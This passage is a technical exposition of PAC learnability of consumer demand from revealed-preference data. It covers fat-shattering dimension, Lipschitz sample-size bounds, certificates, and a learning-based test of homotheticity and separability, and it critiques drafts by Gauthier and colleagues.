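Even a good method can fail on an unlucky sample, for example if all fifty budgets are nearly identical. *Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for this with two numbers. The accuracy ε is the largest acceptable average demand error, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. A class of demand functions is learnable if some algorithm, given a sample of size m(ε, δ), returns a function with an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where m grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 in 100 analysts who each drew their own sample of that size would each have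 an average error below half a unit.

The same sample size has to work for every demand function in the class and every distribution of budgets. This makes the definition demanding but useful, because the analyst doesn't know the shopper's demand function or which budget distributions would make it hard to learn.

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked in 2006 whether demand functions are learnable in this sense. According to *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015), they were the first to treat revealed preference as a learning problem. They found that demand is not learnable if the analyst assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, but is learnable if she also assumes a limit on how fast demand can change. Both results depend on a measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

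### Fat-shattering dimension

Suppose each of n different points on the horizontal axis has a vertical interval of width γ, at a height that can differ from point to point. A pattern specifies whether a function's graph passes above or below each interval, so there are 2ⁿ patterns. With three intervals there are eight, such as above-below-above. A class of functions *shatters* the intervals if it contains a function for every pattern. Its *fat-shattering dimension* at width γ is the largest number of intervals it can shatter.

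Straight tracks can shatter two gates but never three. If the middle gate is at or above the line joining the outer two, no straight track can pass below both outer gates and above the middle one. If the middle gate is below that line, no straight track can pass above both outer gates and below the middle one. For demand functions, each gate corresponds to a budget, the track's height there to a bundle, and the edges of the band to two parallel lines (or planes, with more goods).

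When a class shatters a set of budgets, knowing which side the shopper took at some of them doesn't help predict which side the shopper will take at the rest. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets of budgets, no fixed number of observations can guarantee accurate predictions at other budgets.

### Why increasing, concave utility is not enough

The class of all demand functions generated by increasing, concave utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. Suppose bread and cheese both cost $1, and we observe a person's choices at a hundred incomes between $10 and $11, a cent apart. At each income, she spends nine tenths of her money on either bread or cheese and the rest on the other. She could follow any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns without violating the strong axiom. Because she always spends everything, she can afford a bundle she chose at one income only at that income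 or a higher one. Revealed preference therefore runs from larger incomes to smaller ones and can't form a cycle, so every pattern fits some increasing, strictly concave utility function. The same argument works for any number of incomes between $10 and $11.

For any sample size n, there can be 2n such incomes, all equally likely. After n purchases, at least half of the incomes remain unobserved. At each of those, the two possible bundles are at least 11.3 units apart, so any prediction is off by at least 5.65 units on average over the two possibilities. Over all the incomes, the expected error is therefore at least 2.8 units for some of the patterns, whatever the algorithm. A larger sample would eventually remove this error, but the same bound would then hold for a distribution over more incomes.

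### Limiting how fast demand can change

The patterns in this example require a person to swap eight loaves for eight wedges because she has one more cent. A *Lipschitz constant* rules this out. Demand has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two budgets,

‖x(p, I) − x(p′, I′)‖ ≤ L · ‖(p, I) − (p′, I′)‖.

If L is 5, purchases can change by at most 5 units for each dollar of distance between budgets. Two incomes at which the person makes opposite choices must then be at least $2.26 apart, so they can't both lie between $10 and $11.

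For the bread and cheese shopper with $8 and both prices at $1, purchases change by up to about 4.6 units per dollar, depending on which prices and incomes move. If bread costs 50 cents, her purchases of bread alone change at a rate of 16 loaves per dollar. No single L would work for prices down to zero, so Gauthier and colleagues restrict prices and incomes to bounded ranges that stay above zero. They also assume that the analyst knows L. If two observed purchases differ by too much, the data show that a proposed L is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough, because demand may change faster between the observed budgets.

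With a known L, the fat-shattering dimension is finite, and a short argument shows how large it can be.

1. **Shattered budgets must be far apart.** Take any two budgets in a shattered set and choose the pattern that passes below the lower gate and above the higher one. Demand must change by more than γ between them. Since it changes by at most L per dollar, the budgets are more than γ/L apart.

2. **Only so many budgets fit.** With ℓ goods, a budget has ℓ prices and an income, so it is a point in ℓ + 1 dimensions. If points in a box must keep a minimum distance from one another, halving that distance makes room for about 2^(ℓ+1) times as many. The fat-shattering dimension is therefore at most C(L/γ)^(ℓ+1), where C depends only on the ranges of prices and incomes.

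3. **The dimension determines the sample size.** A theorem of Beigman and Vohra turns a finite dimension d(ε) into a sufficient sample size of order (1/ε²)[ln²(1/ε) · d(ε) + ln(1/δ)].

Putting these together gives the bound as Gauthier and colleagues state it:

m(ε, δ) = O( (1/ε²) [ ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ) ] ).

The O hides a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so the formula shows how the required sample grows but not how many receipts to collect. Apart from logarithms, the main term grows as 1/ε to the power ℓ + 3:

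| Goods | Halving ε multiplies the bound by | Doubling L multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 128 | 32 |
| 9 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

Increasing confidence requires far less additional data than increasing accuracy. With two goods, L = 5 and ε = 0.5, the first term in the square brackets is about 480. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the second term only from 3.0 to 5.3.

Some of the growth is avoidable. Doubling all prices and income leaves the budget unchanged, so if purchases depend only on what the shopper can afford, one of the ℓ + 1 dimensions is redundant. Dividing every price by income removes that dimension. Halving ε then multiplies the bound by 16 with two goods and by 64 with four.

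The packing argument doesn't assume that the shopper maximizes utility, so the bound also covers people who don't, as long as their purchases change gradually. But the bound probably overstates how much data an analyst needs for a utility maximizer, because the argument doesn't exclude the behavior that revealed preference rules out. The argument also requires a limit on how sharply purchases respond to prices as well as to income. The 2024 draft described the learnable class as demand functions with a Lipschitz bound on income alone, which isn't enough for step 1 because purchases could still swing sharply when prices change. The 2026 draft's definition covers both.

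A class of demand functions can still be learnable when the quantities are recorded with error. Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994), in *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, showed that with certain kinds of noise, a class is learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every width. The analyst then has to look for a function that passes near the data, because the true one no longer passes exactly through them.

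### One good algorithm or every good fit

Two claims about a sample are easy to confuse:

- Some algorithm probably returns a demand function close to the true one.
- Probably, every demand function in the class that fits the data is close to the true one.

The tests depend on the second claim. An analyst who picks any function that fits the data and sets a rejection threshold from the learning bound has to know that this function is close to the true demand function. To guarantee the power of an exact test, she has to know that no member of the class far from the true function also fits the data.

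An analyst may be able to learn a class of demand functions even when some functions in the class fit her data but are wrong at most other budgets. Suppose each person in a class buys wine either at few or no budgets, or at all but a few. Each person who buys wine always buys the same amount, and no two people buy the same amount. The analyst can learn this class by predicting "no wine" until she sees a purchase of wine, because the amount then identifies the person. If she has seen many budgets without wine, the person probably buys it rarely, so "no wine" is nearly right. But the class also contains someone who buys wine at every budget except the ones she observed. His demand function fits her data perfectly and may be wrong at almost every other budget.

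Beigman and Vohra's theorem, as Gauthier and colleagues state it in both their 2024 and 2026 drafts, establishes only the first claim, that an algorithm exists. In the 2026 draft, Gauthier and colleagues define n(ε, δ) as the smallest sample size at which some algorithm succeeds, but their proofs assume that every fitting function in the class is close at this sample size, which doesn't follow from the definition.

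The second claim is nevertheless true for Lipschitz demand, and a direct argument proves it. We can divide the range of budgets into K cells so small that no two budgets in a cell are more than ε/(4L) apart. In a cell that contains an observed purchase, the true function and any function that fits the data and has Lipschitz constant L both stay within ε/4 of that purchase, so they differ by at most ε/2. In a cell without a purchase, they differ by at most D, the greatest distance between any two possible bundles.

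It remains to show that new budgets rarely land in empty cells. A cell with probability q is still empty after n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it contributes q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected probability of landing in an empty cell. Each contribution is at most 1/(2n), so the K cells together contribute at most K/(2n). If n is at least DK/(εδ), the probability of landing in an empty cell exceeds ε/(2D) in at most a fraction δ of samples. In the other samples, every fitting function has an average demand error of at most ε/2 + D · ε/(2D) = ε.

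Since K grows as (L/ε)^(ℓ+1), this sample size grows as (1/ε)^(ℓ+2), slightly slower than the published bound. As δ shrinks, it grows faster than that bound, in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), although a more careful treatment of the empty cells would improve this. The proofs of Gauthier and colleagues therefore remain valid if a sample size of this kind replaces n(ε, δ).

General theory also supports the second claim. Anthony and Bartlett (2000), in *Function learning from interpolation*, used the fat-shattering dimension to characterize the classes of functions for which every algorithm that approximately interpolates the data performs well. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, describe a strong link between learnability and uniform laws of large numbers, under which sample averages are close to true averages for all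 functions in a class at once. Under such a law, a function that fits the sample, and so has zero average error on it, must also have a small true average error.

The cell argument requires the fitted function to respect L. The utility functions from the Afriat inequalities generally don't lead to such a demand function. They are minimums of linear functions, so their indifference curves consist of straight pieces, and demand jumps from one end of a piece to the other when relative prices pass its slope. An analyst who used the resulting demand function would fit the data perfectly, but the cell argument would not guarantee that the function is accurate.

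### Certificates

All of these bounds require L, which an analyst rarely knows. Kübler and colleagues avoid needing L by using revealed preference to work out, from the data themselves, how far apart the demands of any two preferences that rationalize the data can be.

Suppose a shopper has made two purchases:

| Day | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Income | Loaves | Wedges of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
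| 1 | $1 | $2 | $28 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | $28 | 9 | 10 |

If she had $20 and both prices were $1, she could afford the day 1 bundle for $19, so she must strictly prefer whatever she buys to that bundle. Her new purchase can't have been affordable on day 1, or she would have bought it then. If she buys b loaves and c wedges, this means that b + 2c is greater than 28. Since b + c = 20, she must buy more than eight wedges. By the same reasoning, her day 2 choice implies that she must buy more than eight loaves.

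The two purchases narrow the possible demand for bread from between zero and twenty loaves to between eight and twelve. At this budget, any two preferences that rationalize the data lead to bundles less than 5.7 units apart. If the analyst predicts ten of each good, she is off by less than 2.9 units. This bound requires no assumption about L.

The analyst takes all the bundles that would exhaust a new budget and discards any that the data show to be worse than something else the person could afford. A utility maximizer's true choice is never discarded. Kübler and colleagues proved that if preferences are smooth and the observed purchases eventually fill a region, then for any ε there is a finite number of observations after which all remaining bundles lie within ε of the true choice. After that many observations, this is true at every price vector in a given closed and bounded set. If the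 observed budgets are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the guarantee holds with probability one.

The required number of observations depends on the person's preferences, so the analyst can't calculate it in advance. But linear inequalities describe the surviving bundles, so she can calculate the current ε at any point and stop collecting data when it is small enough. For any two bundles between which the person isn't indifferent, some finite number of purchases will reveal which one the person prefers, but no fixed number is enough to rank every pair.

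The reasoning behind certificates assumes that the person maximizes utility. Certificates can help an analyst who accepts that assumption and wants to know whether preferences are homothetic. But if a man judges wine by its price, the discarded bundles might include the one he would buy. Kübler and colleagues aim to establish when inference is possible in principle, and they say that their results are not directly applicable in empirical work.

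They also extend the result to data that contain only prices, each person's income and everyone's total purchases. When one person's income changes and the others' don't, the change in the total shows how that person's purchases respond. With enough variation, this pins down each person's demand to any accuracy. The method can fail if incomes vary only over a limited range. For example, two people with identical homothetic preferences can produce the same totals as a pair in which one person buys slightly more bread and less cheese than they would at every income and the other does the opposite, with differences that depend on prices but not on income. The data can't distinguish the two pairs.

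### Narrower classes and chosen budgets

The general bound grows so quickly because a Lipschitz function can behave differently in every corner of the range of budgets. If the analyst knows that utility has a particular formula, a few numbers determine everything. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, worked out how much this helps for three families:

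- *Linear* utility adds up a fixed value for each unit of each good, as in a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.
- *Separable piecewise-linear concave* utility also adds up values across goods, but the value per unit falls in steps as the quantity rises.
- *Constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) utility has the form (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_ℓ x_ℓ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ determines how readily the person swaps one good for another. The analyst knows ρ but not the weights.

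Their bounds, up to constants, are as follows, where s is the number of steps per good and q is the number of binary digits needed to write each unknown value.

| Utility | Random budgets | Budgets the analyst chooses one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | [ℓ ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε | qℓ |
| Piecewise linear | [ℓs ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε | qsℓ |
| CES, known ρ | [ℓ ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε | a constant |

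With random budgets, halving ε roughly doubles the bound, regardless of the number of goods. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an improvement from quadratic to linear growth in 1/ε, but this understates the improvement, because their general bound grows as (1/ε)^(ℓ + 3).

Linear utility with two goods shows where these rates come from. The person spends everything on bread if its price relative to cheese is below a₁/a₂, and everything on cheese if it is above. The analyst only has to find this threshold. After n random budgets, the analyst knows the threshold lies between the highest relative price at which the person bought bread and the lowest at which they bought cheese. The chance that a new budget falls in that gap averages at most 2/(n + 1), so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

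An analyst who chooses the budgets can narrow the gap much faster by always testing its middle. Each purchase then halves the gap, so twenty purchases shrink it by a factor of about a million. If the threshold has q binary digits, she finds it exactly after about q purchases, which is why ε doesn't appear in the last column.

For CES utility with a known ρ, one purchase can be enough to determine the weights. At the best bundle, each good's weight is proportional to its price times x^(1−ρ), where x is the quantity bought. Suppose ρ is ½ and a person buys four loaves at $1 each and one wedge at $2. The weights are in the ratio 1 × √4 to 2 × √1, so they are equal. If goods are divisible and ρ is below 1, a purchase from a random budget would determine the weights just as well, so the bound for random budgets is far from tight in this case.

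Demand from linear utility jumps at the threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Gauthier and colleagues present these families as ways of narrowing their general class, but linear utility lies outside it. A Lipschitz bound is sufficient for learning but not necessary, because a class can contain functions that jump and still be easy to learn if a few numbers determine where the jumps are.

In *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, Zhang and Conitzer studied another such class, in which a buyer values each good separately but wants at most k of them. When the analyst chooses the prices, a modified binary search learns the buyer's values using close to the fewest purchases possible. When prices are random, choosing any values that fit the data best is enough, so the second of the two claims holds for this class as well as the first.

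Choosing budgets helps much less when the analyst assumes only that demand has Lipschitz constant L. To learn demand to within ε everywhere, she has to place budgets about ε/L apart across the whole range, since she can't infer demand at one budget from a purchase at a distant one. The number of budgets she needs still grows as (L/ε)^(ℓ+1), so halving ε multiplies it by 8 with two goods and by 32 with four.

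### Choices between two options

In many experiments, people choose between two options instead of from a budget. In 2021, Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Nicolas Lambert proved convergence and finite-sample results for such data. Kübler and colleagues note that convergence here requires a condition on preferences that is weaker than "more is better". Gauthier and colleagues compare the restriction behind the finite-sample results to a Lipschitz condition, except that the required sample size may depend on the person's unknown preferences. In that case, an analyst knows that some finite sample is enough but can't say in advance how large it must be.

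For choices between two options, the counterpart of the fat-shattering dimension is the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of choice problems for which a theory allows every possible combination of answers. For expected utility, it grows only in proportion to the number of states of the world, so a moderate number of choices can be enough to contradict the theory or, if the theory is right, to predict most other choices.

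Preferences under more flexible theories of uncertainty are harder to learn. In Choquet expected utility, the weights a person puts on events need not add up like probabilities, and the VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. In max-min expected utility, a person considers several possible sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favorable one. With three or more states, its VC dimension is infinite, so no finite sample of choices is large enough to learn such preferences under every distribution of choice problems.

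## Running the learning-based test

The naive procedure checks the restriction on a single fitted demand function. For the bread and cheese shopper, the result depends on which function the analyst's software returns. Her actual demand function and the rule "spend three quarters on bread" both fit her three receipts, but only the rule satisfies the homotheticity condition.

More receipts alone don't solve the problem, because a fitted function is almost never exactly right. For a homothetic shopper, it might put 75.01% of spending on bread at one income and 74.99% at another. The restriction is then slightly above zero, and an analyst who requires exactly zero will reject nearly everyone. She could instead search the class for a function that fits and reject only if none exists, but that is the exact test and takes just as much computation.

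Gauthier and colleagues use the learning bound to avoid this problem. With enough purchases at random budgets, every sufficiently smooth demand function that fits them is probably close to the true one. Checking one of these functions is then nearly as good as checking them all, as long as the analyst allows for the remaining error when she sets how far from zero a result must be to count as a rejection.

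### The algorithm

The test needs a restriction R that, as before, assigns each demand function a number equal to zero exactly when the function belongs to the class.

- *Continuity*: a small demand error changes R only a little. If the average demand error between two functions is below s, their values of R differ by less than γ(s), and γ(s) shrinks to zero as s does.
- *Regularity*: a demand function far from the class has a value of R well above zero. If its average demand error from every member of the class is at least ε, then R is at least λ(ε), which is a positive number.

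The February 2026 draft by Gauthier and colleagues then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose ε, the smallest distance from the class that the test should reliably detect, and δ, the acceptable chance of error.
2. Choose a number t large enough that 2γ(ε/t) is less than λ(ε).
3. Draw n budgets at random and record the purchases. The sample must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the learnable class that fits the purchases is within ε/t of the true demand function.
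4. Pick any function in the learnable class that fits all the purchases.
5. Compute R for that function, and reject if it is above γ(ε/t).

To prove this, let g be the shopper's true demand function and x the fitted one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average demand error between them is below ε/t, so by continuity R(x) is within γ(ε/t) of R(g).

If the shopper's preferences are in the class, then R(g) = 0. Unless the sample is one of the unlucky ones, R(x) is then below γ(ε/t) and the test doesn't reject, so the size is at most δ.

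Now suppose her demand function is at least ε away from the class. By regularity, R(g) is at least λ(ε), so R(x) is above λ(ε) − γ(ε/t). This bound is larger than γ(ε/t) by Step 2, so the test rejects. Again, it can fail to reject only on an unlucky sample, so its power is at least 1 − δ.

Only the power guarantee uses regularity. An analyst who knows γ but not λ can still control how often she wrongly rejects a member of the class, but she can't say how far outside the class a shopper must be before the test will probably detect it. This is true of betweenness preferences, because their known restriction is necessary but may not be sufficient, so some shoppers outside the class might satisfy it.

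In the 2024 draft, the test ran in rounds. If a round didn't reject, the analyst chose a smaller ε and a smaller δ and tried again with a larger sample. Each round brought another chance of a wrong rejection. If every round used new purchases and wrongly rejected 5% of members, twenty rounds would wrongly reject 64% of them. The draft required δ to shrink towards zero, but didn't require it to shrink quickly. If the error rate in each round were 5% divided by the round number (5%, 2.5%, 1.67% and so on), the sum of the rates would grow without limit, and the procedure could eventually reject every member. Halving δ each round, starting from 2.5%, would keep the total below 5%. The 2026 version avoids the problem by making a single decision.

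### A threshold in numbers

We can work out γ and λ by hand for a version of the homotheticity restriction that uses no derivatives. Draw one price vector p and two incomes, I and J. If the shopper's preferences are homothetic, her purchases at income I are I/J times her purchases at income J. So let R be the average size of the discrepancy:

R(x) = average of ‖x(p, I) − (I/J) · x(p, J)‖.

Suppose the analyst draws incomes uniformly between $5 and $35, independently of each other and of prices.

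**Continuity.** Suppose we replace x with a function whose average demand error from x is s. The first term changes by s on average. The factor I/J multiplies the change in the second term, and since I averages $20 and J is never below $5, the second term adds at most 4s. The total change is at most 5s, so γ(s) = 5s.

**Regularity.** Average x(p, J)/J over all incomes J to get the shopper's typical purchases per dollar at prices p. Multiplying these by I gives a demand function that is proportional to income. The distance from a bundle to an average of other bundles is never more than its average distance from them, so the average demand error between x and this new function is at most R(x). If x is at least ε away from every demand function that is proportional to income, R(x) must therefore be at least ε, and λ(ε) = ε. (The new function may not come from a utility function, so ε here measures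 the distance to all demand functions proportional to income, not only those of utility maximizers.)

Now let ε be 0.2 units. Step 2 requires 2 × 5 × 0.2/t to be less than 0.2, so t must be above 10. With t = 11, the analyst has to learn demand to within about 0.018 units, and she rejects if R is above 5 × 0.018, or about 0.09. On all but the unlucky samples, the results are:

| True demand function | Its value of R | Value of R for the fitted function | Result |
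|---|---|---|---|
| In the class | 0 | Below 0.091 | Pass |
| At least 0.2 from the class | At least 0.2 | Above 0.109 | Rejection |
| Outside the class but less than 0.2 from it | Above 0 | Could be on either side of 0.091 | Either |

The bread and cheese shopper is an easy case for the test. With both prices at $1, her purchases at income I differ from the scaled purchases by 2(1 − I/J) loaves, and by the same number of wedges in the opposite direction. Averaged over the two incomes, R is about 1.9. The fitted function's value is within 0.09 of R, so the test rejects unless the sample is unlucky.

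When both prices and income vary, the learning bound for two goods grows as the fifth power of the accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors, so learning demand 11 times more accurately multiplies the bound by 11⁵, or about 160,000. Much of the bound's size in this test comes from the size of γ relative to λ, which depends on the restriction and not on the shopper.

### Small errors in demand, large errors in its slope

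Gauthier and colleagues build most of their restrictions from derivatives, and a Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee that such restrictions are continuous. For example, we can change any smooth demand function by adding sin(kI)/k² loaves of bread at each income I and removing cheese of the same value. With k = 100, this ripple never changes the consumer's bread purchases by more than 0.0001 loaves, and it changes the number of loaves she buys with an extra dollar by at most 0.01. But the ripple's second derivative is −sin(kI), whose size averages about 0.64 even as k grows and the demand error vanishes. The drafts test homotheticity with the second derivative in income, so there is no γ for that restriction.

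The corrected condition, x − I · ∂x/∂I = 0, uses only the first derivative, so this ripple doesn't affect it once k is large. A slightly larger ripple, sin(kI)/(10k), does. The condition holds exactly for a shopper who always spends three quarters of her money on bread, with incomes averaging $20 and prices of $1. Adding the larger ripple to her demand produces an average discrepancy of about 1.8 units for every large k, although the demand error is again close to zero. The ripple raises the Lipschitz constant by a bounded amount that doesn't depend on k. If incomes come in whole cents, a ripple with k = 100π is zero at every possible income, so it could not be detected from receipts.

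Such ripples are consistent with utility maximization. With two goods, the main requirement is that a compensated rise in the price of bread never increases purchases of bread. At prices near $1, this ripple is too gentle to violate that requirement.

The 2024 draft argued that taking a derivative is continuous because it is a linear operation. Linear operations on lists of numbers are always continuous, but linear operations on functions need not be, as the ripples show. The 2026 draft contains a correct continuity result, but it measures the distance between two demand functions by the largest gap in their purchases or in their derivatives, so it assumes that the derivatives are close instead of proving it. The learning bound guarantees only a small average gap in purchases, so the result can't be used in the proof of size and power. The draft also requires every demand function to be twice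 continuously differentiable, but this doesn't rule out the ripples, which can be differentiated any number of times.

What does help is a single bound on higher derivatives that applies to every function in the learnable class. Let f be the gap between the fitted and true purchases of one good as income changes, and suppose that its second derivative is never larger than M. Over a small step h in income, the slope of f is close to (f(I + h) − f(I))/h, with an error of at most Mh/2. If the average size of f is e, then, away from the ends of the income range,

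average size of the slope ≤ 2e/h + Mh/2.

Shortening the step h increases the first term but reduces the second. The bound is smallest at h = 2√(e/M), where it equals 2√(eM). For example, if M = 1 and the demand error is 0.0001, the slopes differ by at most 0.02 on average. Continuity therefore holds, and the same argument works for responses to prices. The Slutsky terms in the separability restriction are sums and products of purchases and slopes, all of which are bounded, so the restriction is continuous too.

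The square root makes the test more demanding. If λ(ε) is proportional to ε, an analyst who wants to halve ε has to learn demand twice as accurately when γ(s) = 5s, but four times as accurately when γ grows as the square root of s. Under the Lipschitz learning bound for two goods, that multiplies the sample by about 1,000 instead of 32. The multiplier falls to about 128 if second derivatives are bounded, because such functions are easier to learn than functions that are merely Lipschitz. For restrictions that use second derivatives, the analyst needs a bound on third derivatives, and halving ε requires eight times the accuracy. This is another reason to prefer the corrected homotheticity condition, and the version with two incomes avoids the problem.

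### When regularity fails

Gauthier and colleagues check continuity but not regularity in their proofs for the homotheticity and separability restrictions, and regularity can fail for weak separability.

The earlier shopper's utility is x₁ plus a function of goods 2, 3 and 4, and the goods are split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Her ranking of goods 3 and 4 depends on good 2. The separability equations can't detect this dependence, but the 2026 draft excludes her case by requiring nonzero income effects.

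If the utility from good 1 instead curves very slightly, so that each extra unit adds a little less than the one before, goods 3 and 4 have tiny income effects and the shopper meets the requirement. But every term in the equations includes an income effect of good 3 or good 4, so R is tiny too. The ranking of goods 3 and 4 still depends just as much on good 2, so her demand function remains about as far from the class as before. By making the curve slighter, we can bring R as close to zero as we like without bringing her any closer to separability, so no positive λ(ε) works for all such shoppers.

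To restore regularity, the analyst has to assume that income effects in each group exceed some minimum size. With that assumption and common bounds on enough derivatives, a standard compactness argument shows that a positive λ(ε) exists. But the argument doesn't give a value for λ(ε), which step 2 of the algorithm requires. The size guarantee still holds because it doesn't use λ.

### Picking a function that fits

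In step 4, the analyst picks any fitting function in the learnable class. Finding one can be difficult because the function must pass through every purchase, respect the limits on how fast demand and its slopes can change, and have the derivatives that the restriction uses.

A utility function from the Afriat inequalities is generally unsuitable, because its demand function has jumps. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) add in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Utility functions built this way take as much space to write down as the data, so they "tend to overfit the data".

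*Revealed preference and differentiable demand* (Lee and Wong, 2005) proves that a smooth alternative always exists if the data satisfy the strong axiom. But it may have to be extremely steep, as it would for the person who swaps eight loaves for eight wedges when income changes by one cent.

Gauthier and colleagues also restrict their derivative-based tests to demand functions that come from preferences, which makes the fitting harder. With three or more goods, the fitted function's Slutsky matrix must be symmetric at every budget. Each entry contains the product of a quantity and an income effect, x_j · ∂x_i/∂I, and the analyst knows neither at budgets she hasn't observed. Varian's conditions for weak separability also contain products of unknowns, which is why linear programming can't solve them.

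For many restrictions, the analyst can drop the requirement that the fitted demand function come from a preference. She can compute the separability equations, for example, for any smooth function. The proof of size and power assumes that the shopper's own demand function comes from a preference, but the fitted function only has to be close to it in purchases and slopes.

Some quantities do need a rational fit. One is the *equivalent variation* of a price change, the change in income that would have had the same effect on the shopper's welfare. If the fitted Slutsky matrix isn't symmetric and several prices change, the calculated welfare loss can depend on the order in which the analyst changes them. Gauthier and colleagues use continuity to build confidence intervals for such measures. If every fitting function is within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ, the estimate from any of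 them is within γ(ε) of the true value with the same probability.

### Does the test run in polynomial time?

Gauthier and colleagues state that polynomial-time tests become possible for classes such as weakly separable preferences if the analyst tolerates a small chance of wrongly rejecting a member of the class. Their learning theorem bounds the number of purchases she must collect, but not the time a computer then needs to find a suitable function.

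The 2024 draft credits Beigman and Vohra with an efficient algorithm for finding the demand function. But Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe the same work as showing that a finite number of observations is enough, and present their own paper as the start of research on efficient methods. Their fast algorithm for linear utility narrows down a price threshold for every pair of goods. They extend the idea to a fast algorithm for utility that is the sum of a separate concave function for each good, with bounded second derivatives. Balcan and colleagues later found a fast algorithm for linear utility that needs close to the fewest possible observations. For other families, they give sample sizes but not necessarily fast algorithms.

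An analyst cannot use these algorithms to test weak separability, because the utility functions they fit already have that property. Each function adds up a separate score for each good, which makes it weakly separable however the goods are grouped.

It is easier to show that the test runs in polynomial time if the fitted function need not come from a preference. The analyst can lay a grid over the range of budgets and treat the purchases at each grid point as unknowns. Limits on how much purchases and slopes change between neighboring points are then linear inequalities, as is the requirement that the function pass close to the observed purchases. Linear programming can solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of grid points. The analyst can then easily compute R by evaluating the fitted function at thousands of simulated budgets, without collecting more data.

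For a fixed number of goods, the procedure is polynomial in 1/ε, but the exponent rises with each additional good. A grid over prices and income with 100 points in each direction has a million points for two goods and 10²⁰ for nine. The data requirement grows similarly. With nine goods, learning demand 11 times more accurately multiplies the Lipschitz bound on the data requirement by 11¹², or about three trillion.

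Echenique's proof that the exact test for weak separability is NP-complete also uses nine goods. This is consistent with the learning-based result because his proof concerns how computation grows with the number of purchases, while the learning-based test replaces a hard search through the data with an easier calculation that needs many more purchases. An analyst with 600 purchases of nine goods may find the exact test too slow and have too little data for the learning-based test.

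### What the analyst has to know

The guarantee depends on several things that a list of receipts doesn't contain.

- **The limits on demand.** These are the Lipschitz constant L and, for restrictions with derivatives, a bound on higher derivatives. If the true limit is higher than the analyst assumes, the sample may be too small and the error rate above δ.
- **The function γ.** It sets the rejection threshold, so an error here changes the size of the test directly.
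- **The function λ.** It determines how accurately the analyst has to learn demand for the power guarantee to hold.
- **The distribution of budgets.** The analyst must draw budgets independently from one distribution and use the same distribution to average the restriction. A laboratory experiment can arrange this. Grocery prices usually drift from week to week, so consecutive shopping trips are not independent draws.

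γ is easy to set incorrectly, as the 2024 draft shows. In that draft, γ had the reverse role and converted a value of the restriction into a demand error. For the size guarantee to hold, γ could be no larger than the smallest possible demand error between a member of the class and a demand function with at least that value of the restriction. In the appendix, γ was instead the largest demand error among simulated pairs of demand functions with a small value of the restriction. Two homothetic shoppers can have very different tastes, so this maximum can be large even when the restriction is exactly zero. As written, the rule could reject a shopper whose fitted demand function is perfectly homothetic.

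For real data, the 2024 draft replaces the distribution of budgets with the observed budgets. This is convenient, but it doesn't make the observed budgets independent.

According to the draft, its procedure also works for any kind of choice set, such as budgets with quantity discounts, provided the analyst can learn demand from the choices. But the restriction has to suit the setting. The Slutsky equations assume that each good has one price, so an analyst who sees only discounted budgets would have to derive new equations or learn how the shopper would behave without discounts.

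### Measurement error

So far, every fitted function has had to match the purchases exactly. Receipts and surveys contain mistakes, and a function that follows each mistake would have wild slopes. Errors may also leave no function in the learnable class that passes through all the points.

The 2024 draft allows for recording errors added to each purchase, if the errors are independent, average zero, have a variance below a known limit and come from a distribution without jumps. Under these conditions, it applies the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues that a learnable class of functions remains learnable from noisy observations. The 2026 draft keeps the result for errors that average zero.

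Step 4 of the algorithm then has to change. Instead of picking any function that matches the data, the analyst can pick the function in the class with the smallest average squared distance from the recorded purchases. Because the errors average zero and don't depend on the budget, the expected squared distance for any candidate function x splits into two parts:

E‖recorded purchase − x‖² = E‖true demand − x‖² + E‖error‖².

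The last term is the same for every candidate, so over all budgets the true demand function has the smallest total. The analyst has only a sample, so she also needs uniform convergence, which means that sample averages are close to true averages for every function in the class at once. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* that, for bounded functions, uniform convergence is equivalent to a finite fat-shattering dimension. They also proved that it is equivalent to *agnostic* learnability, which means that an algorithm can do nearly as well as the best function in the class even when no function in the class fits the data. Uniform convergence to within γ corresponds to agnostic learning to within γ/2.

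The test needs more data when purchases are noisy. Suppose the errors in one good have a standard deviation of 0.25 units, and the analyst wants to know demand near a particular budget to within 0.018 units, as in the earlier example. Averaging m purchases reduces the typical error to 0.25/√m, so she needs about 190 purchases near that budget, whereas one would be enough without noise.

Errors that don't average zero can make the test reject a shopper whose preferences are homothetic. If she forgets to record one loaf on every trip, her recorded purchases of bread are no longer proportional to income. They miss the homotheticity condition by exactly one loaf at every budget, so a larger sample makes the test more likely to reject homotheticity.

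Exact tests need a separate adjustment for noise. In 2021, Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev developed a general revealed-preference method that allows for measurement error. Gauthier and colleagues object that, for classes such as weakly separable preferences, the method's simulations may require solving an NP-hard problem many times instead of once.

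## What a rejection proves and what a pass leaves open

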